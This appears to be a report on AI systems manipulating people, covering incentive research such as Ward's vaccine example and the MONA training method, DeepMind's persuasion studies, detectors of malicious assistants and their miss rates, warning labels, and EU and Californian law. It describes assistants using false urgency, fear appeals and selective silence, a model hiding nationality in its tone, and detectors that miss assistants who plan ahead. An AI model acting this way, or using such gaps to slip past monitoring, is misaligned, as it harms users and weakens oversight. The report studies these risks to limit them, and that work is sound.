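An assistant that has no reason to manipulate its own user may still have one to manipulate somebody else's. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people who want different mixes of two vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that learns what its user wants by observing what people do. One assistant could poison the other's user so that she can't say what she wants. Her assistant would then learn the wrong goal and make vaccines that suit the first assistant's user better.

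A seller's agent could do something milder, such as persuading a shopper to tell her own agent that she cares only about one brand. Cutting the path through the seller's preferences would not prevent this, because the agent's influence runs through the shopper's preferences. The agent's designer would have to treat everyone's preferences as delicate.

Ward suggests training assistants to assume that people want similar things. Another person's choices then help an assistant infer what its own user wants, so it has more to gain from observing that person than from controlling them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this is a temporary solution at best, because an assistant that has learned what its user wants has nothing more to learn from the other person. Ward agreed that this was a problem, and added that the assumption might be false and that an assistant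 might interrogate the other person for information.

Ward also proves that manipulation can make someone's preferences impossible to learn. If a manipulator can make a person do anything, and doesn't care which person does what, an observer can learn nothing about what she wants from her behaviour. This is true even if nobody has manipulated her, as long as the observer can't rule it out. In practice, less information would be lost, but the problem affects any method that estimates natural preferences from records of people's choices, because other companies' agents may already have influenced those choices.

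### Influence without an incentive

An agent can change people even if training gives it no reason to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found this when they tested their method, the path-specific objective, on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed this change in preferences but did not stop it, and it did not make the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people the same subjects.

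The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and others try to influence them in many directions. That is less reassuring for people who get most of their news from one chatbot, or who live where the state controls all chatbots.

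MONA removes an incentive from new training, but a model may keep habits from earlier training, such as flattering people. Such habits can be strong. In one run of ordinary training in the loan experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summary and hid it in the tone, probably because it already tended to avoid mentioning it.

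MONA is the only one of these methods that its designers tested on large language models, and neither of their two tasks involved a person the model could manipulate. Ward's proposal relies on an imagined example, and the tests of path-specific objectives and preference-shift penalties used small games and simulated users. Applying those two methods to a chatbot would require estimating what its users would have believed without it. A company could estimate this on average by withholding the chatbot from a randomly chosen group, much as Hackenburg and colleagues used control groups to measure persuasion. But if the chatbot manipulated only the most vulnerable 2% of its users, the effect could easily be too small to detect in an average.

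## Can evaluations, disclosure and law limit the harm?

The company that trains an agent can reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate, but it may also earn money from the agent's influence. Outsiders can test the finished system, require a warning, or outlaw some of its behaviour. All three approaches are least effective against an agent that changes people's decisions without telling obvious lies.

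### Testing a model on people

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation by letting its models try to influence volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges.

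The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour the riskier fund. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in another. A control group read one-sided cards instead. Afterwards, participants could back their choice with money, for example by investing part of their bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or acted. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

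The extra tactics often made no difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. People were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other people. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused the difference. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that uses fewer recognisable tactics will have less influence.

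Results from one setting are also a poor guide to results in another. The model was most effective with investments and least effective with supplements. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The test results can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion, because someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument counts the same as someone the model has frightened into it. King (2026) also cautions, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The researchers changed only the model's instructions. A company that later trained the model on sales would select whatever tactics sold most, whether or not they were among the eight.

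### Two companies' thresholds

Test results can stop a release only if the company has decided what result would be too dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September of that year. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google could then release the model to the public only if it judged that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. If a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google could count that in favour of releasing its own.

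The April 2026 revision still calls the threshold exploratory. For some other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, it added lower thresholds designed to catch significant but less severe risks. It did not add one for manipulation.

In 2023, persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

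OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, though it didn't say which ones persuasion failed to meet. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on investigating misuse and on its rules against using its products for political campaigning.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument unconvincing. He accepts that persuasion needs a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The highest danger level in the 2023 rules described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A company would presumably want to know if its model was getting close to that level.

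Like OpenAI, Google expects manipulation to do its harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. But Google uses this to argue against very costly security to prevent theft of the model, while OpenAI stopped tracking the risk. Slow harm gives people time to respond if somebody is measuring it.

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's list of risks in May 2026, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in Europe and California. The framework sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with this risk better than testing beforehand.

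That is reasonable for influence operations, which may be visible only across many accounts. OpenAI also recognised the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update only once people were using it. But monitoring detects such problems after they have reached users, and it can't detect them in a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately.

OpenAI still bases its approach to the most serious risks on the older framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising that framework because of a new model's hacking ability, not because of concerns about manipulation.

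### Detecting manipulation in conversations

Monitoring also requires a way to recognise manipulation. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models play both users and assistants in eight situations, such as making an investment or reporting misconduct at work. Some assistants had instructions to lead users towards bad decisions. Other models then read the conversations and tried to identify the malicious assistants.

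When the detectors answered yes or no, they almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. When they instead gave a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers used a threshold of 2, they missed only 20%.

Such a low threshold could produce more false alarms, which matter a great deal if most assistants are honest. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 assistants are manipulative. A detector that misses 20% of them will catch 80. If it also flags 5% of the honest assistants, that adds 495 false alarms, and about six in seven of the assistants it flags will be honest.

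The detectors also gave lower scores to malicious assistants that planned their approach in advance, so they were worse at spotting the assistants whose advice users followed more often. Manipulation may be even harder to detect in real conversations, because Akbulut and colleagues found that conversations with real people contained manipulative tactics less often than the artificial ones they generated for comparison. George and colleagues propose that a regulator with access to users' records could also look for drift in users' choices.

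### Does telling people help?

Developers can train software agents to resist exploitation, but people often have to rely on warnings. A warning is easy to give because the company only has to reveal something it already knows. There is little evidence that warnings protect people much.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

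In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels, which reveal a motive, helped people spot the promoted books but did not clearly change what they chose.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is wrong, distinguishes between hiding the intent to influence someone and hiding the means. A label that discloses the intent doesn't tell a shopper that the assistant has left out the best features of a cheaper product. If the assistant learned that tactic in training, the company may not know about it, in which case it couldn't disclose it.

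Labelling influence honestly also leaves other objections in place. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that influence can be wrong because it harms someone, is hard to resist, uses their private information or serves somebody else's interests.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. To show that a system breaks the main ban, a regulator has to establish three things:

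- *Technique.* The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- *Material distortion.* The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and she makes one that she otherwise wouldn't have.
- *Significant harm.* That decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

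A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system distorts people's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training can break the ban even if the company did not intend the manipulation. However, according to the Act's introductory text, common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative.

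Suppose a furniture shop trains its assistant by rewarding it for sales. The assistant learns to tell hesitant customers that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't, and to say little about cheaper sofas. A customer who had planned to spend €400 spends €900 on credit.

The false deadline is clearly deceptive, and the shop's records could prove it. The assistant's silence about cheaper sofas is harder to classify, because human salespeople do the same and everything the assistant says may be true. A regulator might want to show that the assistant learned to do this in training. But the Act doesn't class shopping assistants as high-risk, so the shop doesn't have to keep the detailed technical records required for high-risk uses.

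To prove material distortion, the regulator has to show what the customer would otherwise have done. An experiment can answer this for customers as a group. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot and 26.8% with the neutral one. If the persuasion put nobody off, the share of those choices that it caused was

(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%

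Nobody can tell whether a particular buyer is in that 56%. The experiment also can't show that the chatbot impaired anyone's ability to decide, because good advice changes decisions too.

Whether the harm is significant depends on the customer. An extra €500 could be a serious loss for someone already in debt but a minor one for someone else. The Act covers harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, so many small losses might count, but it doesn't set a minimum amount.

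The related ban would help if the assistant had learned to pressure people with money troubles. It would offer less protection to the gullible users whom Williams and colleagues' model targeted, because gullibility is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

A regulator could probably act against a false deadline more easily under older consumer law than under the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from falsely claiming that an offer is about to end in order to rush a buyer, and nobody has to prove significant harm. The AI Act is more useful against tactics that aren't already on a list of forbidden practices, but those cases are also the hardest to prove.

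### Who enforces the rules?

National authorities enforce the ban. Since August 2025, the Act has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission itself enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has endorsed. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI responded with its new category, which has no levels of capability, and the Commission can judge whether that is enough. The code wouldn't apply to a furniture shop that trained a small open model on its own sales.

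California relies more on transparency. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a shopping assistant led 20 million people to waste $100 each, they would lose $2 billion in total, but millions of separate purchases may not count as a single incident. The law also limits catastrophic risks to a short list of causes, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and manipulation isn't one of them.

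An older Californian law, in force since 2019, addresses the problem more directly. It forbids people to use a bot that conceals that it is a bot in order to deceive someone into a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone whose bot clearly identifies itself does not break this law, however the bot then persuades people. Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that this disclosure may do little to make the bot less persuasive.

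### When the influencer is a government

A furniture shop answers to regulators and courts that it doesn't control. An autocratic government may control both, as well as the agent.

Google's threshold and OpenAI's rules on campaigning apply only to each company's own models or products. A state can train its own model, or adapt one it has downloaded, without showing anyone the test results. It could even use evaluations to make its system more manipulative. Google DeepMind has published its study materials so that others can repeat the studies, and a ministry could use the same procedure to find out which version of its chatbot changes the most minds.

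Disclosure rules have a similar weakness. A government that controls the media can require labels on its critics' messages and leave its own unlabelled. Companies that need the government's permission to operate are unlikely to object.

The European ban applies to public authorities, and people in the EU can challenge their governments in independent courts. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The ban does not protect people outside the EU from manipulation by their own governments. Google's confidence that society can defend itself is least justified where a government can silence its critics.
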